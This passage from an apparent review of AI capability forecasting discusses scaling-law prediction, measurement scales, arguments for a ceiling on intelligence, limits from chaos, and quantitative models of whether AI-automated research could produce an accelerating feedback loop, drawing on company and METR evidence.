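Even the choice of text for measuring the loss mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. On CoQA, a reading task, models trained on one collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the other when the researchers measured the loss on web text, but later when they measured it on computer code. Limited experiments may explain some of the irregularity. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study, but a trend appeared in another that covered a wider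 range of losses.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests how much better task scores can be forecast without relying on the average loss. The usual method fits an S-shaped curve to each task's score as a function of that loss. The paper compares this method with a small neural network whose inputs are a task's scores from the first fifth of a training run and the probabilities that the model being trained gave to 256,000 individual words of text. The network predicts the task's scores for the rest of the run.

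Over 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true loss at every later stage. The network also picked the better of two training runs 77 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the curves. About nine tenths of the reduction in error came from using the earlier scores and a more flexible model, and the rest came from the individual probabilities. Replacing those probabilities with their average gave no benefit over using the scores alone.

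This is good evidence that the average loss discards useful information, but it doesn't make new abilities predictable. The network needs data from part of a training run to predict the rest, and it extrapolates to at most five times as much training. The models had no more than 12 billion parameters, and all the tests were multiple choice. Predicting what a model with a thousand times more compute will do is much harder.

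### Whether any measure is privileged

The S-shaped curves behind IQ scores and Epoch AI's index might seem to make the logarithmic scale the natural one, because they fit the data well on it. But they fit equally well on another scale. In the simplest version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1/(1 + e^(b − θ))

If we define A as e^θ and B as e^b, the same probability is

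A/(A + B)

The two formulas make identical predictions for every question, so no set of answers can be evidence for one over the other. If θ rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, A is multiplied by the same factor each time. θ therefore grows logarithmically with compute while A follows a power law, growing faster than compute if that factor is above ten and slower if it is below ten.

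Time horizons use a familiar unit, but a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as useful. A long job may consist of many short ones that a weaker model could already do separately, or it may depend on one idea that takes a person weeks to find. The horizon also depends on the required reliability. If the error rate is constant and errors are independent, a model's 99 per cent horizon is about 69 times shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. A model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would then reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. The two horizons would grow at the same rate, but an employer who needed the higher reliability would have to wait much longer for a model that could do the same job.

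Rushing and Gomez-Lavin raise a more basic problem: we lack good theories of what AI systems' cognitive abilities are and how they develop. Without such theories, we can't be sure that a test measures an ability that matters outside the test. Loss, index points and horizons all have this weakness, and the best choice among them depends on the question. Index points suit comparisons between models, while the horizon at a stated reliability is a better guide to which jobs a model could take over.

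Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by stating how much compute it takes to reach a specific result. Changing the scale alters the shape of a curve, but not the amount of compute needed to get from one point on it to another. On the trends above, moving from a one-hour to an eight-hour time horizon takes about a year and fifteen times the effective compute. That estimate may be wrong, but it stays the same whether the change is described as 14 index points or as an eightfold increase. Scaling curves can't show how much the change is worth.

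## Whether limits on prediction cap the gains, or research feedback multiplies them

Progress could slow because there is little left to gain from greater intelligence, or speed up because AI systems take over the research that improves AI. In March 2026 François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, argued that intelligence has a ceiling. In a passage quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog, Noahpinion, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", not a quantity like height that can increase indefinitely. He compared raising it to making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere.

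### A ratio with a best possible value

In 2019, Chollet published a formal definition of intelligence based on algorithmic information theory. It rates a system by how efficiently it turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less knowledge and experience counts as more intelligent.

A simple learning problem shows why improvements in data efficiency have a limit. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, all rules of that length are equally likely, and the learner sees examples labelled yes or no. Each label provides at most one bit, so no learner can reliably identify the rule from fewer than 1,000 labels. A learner that needs 10,000 labels could therefore reduce that number by at most a factor of ten, and one that needs 1,100 by at most a factor of 1.1.

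This limit applies to data, not speed. Chollet accepts that machines will be faster and have more memory than people, but thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

Nobody knows how close people are to the bound. Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, so for most real tasks we can't calculate the best possible ratio to compare a person with. Chollet thinks smart people have not quite reached the bound. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not a single number but rejects most of the rest of his argument.

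Human evolution may not show that returns to cognitive investment diminish quickly beyond the human level. Some people argue that it does, because intelligence was so useful to our ancestors that natural selection should have increased it until further gains were hardly worth having. But the brain already uses 15 to 20 per cent of the body's energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. These constraints, which computers don't share, may have stopped the increase while greater intelligence was still valuable.

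### Randomness and chaos

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the unpredictability of the world, rather than a limit on intelligence, puts a ceiling on AI's performance. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they write that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error" due to chance, and that people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

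Suppose an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster says 60 per cent and scores 0.24 on average. Someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and someone who says 55 per cent scores 0.2425. The person who says 55 per cent has achieved three quarters of the possible improvement over 50 per cent, so even a perfect AI could add little.

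This reasoning is sound where the randomness is real, but randomness is hard to tell from ignorance. An election that looks like a coin toss to someone with a few polls might be more predictable to a system with much better data. The prediction about elections is useful because people can test it.

Chaos limits prediction even in a system with no randomness, because small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman, who worked on the parity experiments, argue that this makes greater intelligence less valuable for long-term planning, because complex models lose their advantage over simple ones as forecasts extend further ahead.

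If errors double each day, the number of days a forecast remains useful is

log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error)

With an initial error of a thousandth of the acceptable amount, the forecast lasts about ten days. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten more. Getting those extra ten days by averaging independent readings takes a million times as many readings, because the error of an average falls only as the square root of their number. The returns to measurement are therefore logarithmic, and more intelligence can't supply precision that the measurements lack.

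People don't always need long forecasts, though. Someone who can measure a system each day and correct its course may need to predict only one day ahead. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites John von Neumann's idea that we could predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Chaos can even help a controller, because a small early push has a large later effect. But this works only if the controller can act on the system and predict the effect of each push.

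### What a ceiling leaves open

Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that even if AI forecasts can be only slightly better than ours, small advantages can compound. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds that would be fair if an event had a 55 per cent chance, and a forecaster knows that the chance is 60 per cent. If she stakes a ninth of her money each time, the share that makes it grow fastest in the long run, her money typically grows by about half a per cent per bet and reaches about 160 times the starting amount after 1,000 independent bets. The bookmaker would probably stop taking her bets long before then, so this advantage depends on how others respond.

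Small advantages also multiply when success depends on several factors at once. Branwen suggests that scientific output may be the product of factors such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. If there are ten such factors, improving each by 10 per cent multiplies output by about 2.6.

Smith takes the possibility of a ceiling seriously. A year before Chollet, he suggested that people might be close to the maximum at some tasks, such as making judgements from sparse data. But he argues in Noahpinion that AI could still greatly increase productivity, because companies can run more AI systems by building data centres, while the number of people depends on birth rates. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, so returns measured by the amount of cognitive work are proportional to the number of chips, though extra copies help less when a task's steps depend on one another.

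His other examples rely on speed and memory. Refining rare earths cheaply depends on many small tricks that no single employee knows. An AI system with data from sensors throughout a plant might find such improvements much faster than people do. Smith also suggests that AI systems could use regularities too complicated for a person to grasp, like those that language seems to follow. These are conjectures, but they show why a limit on intelligence, as Chollet defines it, wouldn't necessarily limit what AI can achieve.

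### An AI that designs its successor

In his 2014 argument from computational hardness, Ramez Naam calculated what self-improvement would yield if the effort needed to design a mind of intelligence N grows as N². An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could supply twice the effort. It could then design a mind √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is only about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself.

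Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could simply copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with little effort. The calculation also treats the AI differently from its makers. It assumes that makers at level 1 designed a mind of level 2, but that this mind can design only one of level 1.41.

In his follow-up post, Naam instead assumed that a mind of level 1 can create one of level 2. The table starts from there and applies three rules for how much work it takes to create a mind of a given level, with the same time and hardware for each generation.

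| Generation | Cost grows as N | Cost grows as N² | Cost grows as eᴺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 4 | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| Third AI | 8 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| Fourth AI | 16 | 3.67 | 3.10 |
| Limit | None | 4 | 3.15 |

Under the N² rule, where the difficulty of designing an AI grows with the square of its intelligence, the second AI is 41 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it. Later gains get smaller, and intelligence approaches a limit. This agrees with Naam's conclusion that there is no runaway in almost any case where difficulty grows faster than in proportion to intelligence.

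The limit depends on the assumption that each generation designs a whole mind from scratch. If research accumulates, and each generation only has to improve on the previous design, the step from N to N + 1 takes (N + 1)² − N², or 2N + 1, units of work. A mind of level N works at a rate proportional to N, so each step takes about the same time and progress continues steadily without a limit. More hardware, which Naam held fixed, would speed it up.

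Branwen also denies that a "singularity" requires endless improvement. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who developed the idea, assumed only that improvement would continue well past the human level. Naam's calculation is therefore better evidence against an instant explosion than against AI systems that eventually far exceed humans.

### The returns to research effort

Naam's calculation combined the research effort needed to improve AI software with the extra research effort that the better software supplies. Recent work separates the two. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the hypothesis that AI systems able to do all AI research would start a runaway loop, in which each generation quickly produces a better one.

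Researchers measure software by its *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers reach the same capability with half the training compute. The *return to research*, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling efficiency lets a developer run twice as many of them on the same chips. The outcome then depends on whether r is above or below 1.

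If r is 0.5, keeping up the pace takes four times the effort after each doubling of efficiency, but the developer has only twice as much, so the next doubling takes twice as long. If r is 2, keeping up the pace takes only 1.41 times the effort, so the next doubling takes less time than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that doubling the effort halves the time an improvement takes.

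| Return to research, r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If the pattern in the last row continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. The twentieth would take only half a day, which is hardly plausible if designing, training and testing a model takes weeks. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, argues that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero.

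Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches such a date. For example, if the n-th doubling took 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), each doubling would be quicker than the last, but their total time would grow without limit.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r from historical data. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper takes both to be about threefold a year, which puts r at 1, on the boundary.

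Small changes to these inputs can reverse the answer. In the reviewed studies, estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from a factor of 1.5 for small models to a factor of 10 for all improvements combined. If research effort triples each year, r ranges from about 0.4 to 2.1. The growth in effort is also uncertain, because developers don't publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI assistance.

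An earlier forecast by Tom Davidson had a similarly wide range. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, he thought the software loop could either converge or diverge. He estimated that AI would take a median of 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

### How strong the loop is now

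AI systems don't yet do all the research, so the test also has to include how much they help. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return to research, the proportional increase in research effort from each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and the number of points gained as efficiency rises. Judging from past models, the index rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase.

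If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if outside inputs such as researchers and chips don't grow. With r at 1, this requires each index point to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent (1/6.5).

To see whether AI had reached this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the earlier model was released, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the 15 per cent threshold, and the researchers think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

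A loop below the threshold can still amplify growth from outside inputs. If its strength is s, each unit of that growth leads to s more units through AI's help with research, then s² more, and so on, for a total of 1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s). The table applies this formula to the reported gains, assuming that r is 1 and that each gain is the whole increase in research effort over the 16 points.

| Gain in research productivity | Strength of the loop | Growth in efficiency, compared with no loop |
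|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 1.2 times as fast |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 1.4 times as fast |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3 times as fast |
| About 12 times | 1 | Self-sustaining |

These are long-run effects under constant conditions, so they don't measure how much AI has already accelerated progress. The conclusion also depends on r. If r were 2.1, the fourfold gain would give a strength of about 1.2, above the threshold. But the gains apply to people's work, and researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research inputs, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total effort only about 1.6 times, and the strength falls to 0.19 when r is 1.

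The loop was probably not self-sustaining over this period, but the evidence is too weak to rule that out. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is getting stronger. The gain from the latest few points could be much larger than the average over all 16.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Naam returned to the subject in September 2026 in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* and estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The two lowest rows of survey gains in the table imply that the loop is too weak by a factor of about 3.6 to 7, which overlaps with his range.

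His most informative evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time was about 15 minutes, and it was similar in July alone. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long.

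Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. Researchers may also step in when a model could have finished alone, or give newer models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. But the gap is a good reason not to infer from benchmark scores alone that AI can automate research. Naam also points out that in Anthropic's data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

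Other evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research considerably. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report on Anthropic, where progress accelerated in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of it. METR saw internal data, which makes this important evidence, but outsiders can't check those data, and the report relies on Anthropic's own capability index.

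The same article describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also find that progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than before. They conclude that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. The two findings are compatible, because AI could be making research faster while r is still too low for the acceleration to sustain itself.

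### What could break the loop

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly once it could practise on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that an automated researcher working at ten times human speed, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

If labour contributes a third of research effort and compute for experiments stays fixed, a standard economic formula implies that fifty times the labour produces only 3.7 times the total effort (the cube root of 50). The gain could be even smaller if each experiment needs a fixed amount of compute that better planning can't reduce.

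A shortage of training compute could also stop progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements since 2017 save more compute in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if this pattern continues, automated researchers might discover excellent methods that developers can't use until they have more chips. But developers may have found methods suited to large models because they were building large models. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute would have more reason to look for methods that work at small scale.

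Progress could also come in a short burst. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts because AI is likely to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster.

Growing revenue could pay for more compute and keep the loop going. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) analyses when this spending maximises a company's profit. The recent growth in training spending fits their model only if the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to model quality, as roughly its 0.77 power. With a scaling exponent of 0.3 for parameters and data, 100 times the training compute doubles quality as they define it and raises that price about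 1.7 times. If data run short or hardware stops improving, continuing this growth in spending no longer maximises profit.

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence in all domains. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which determine AI's effect on the economy. Research could accelerate in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while progress remains slow on tasks that require data from the physical world. But a narrow system might eventually discover how to learn from much less data, and the acceleration could then spread to those tasks.
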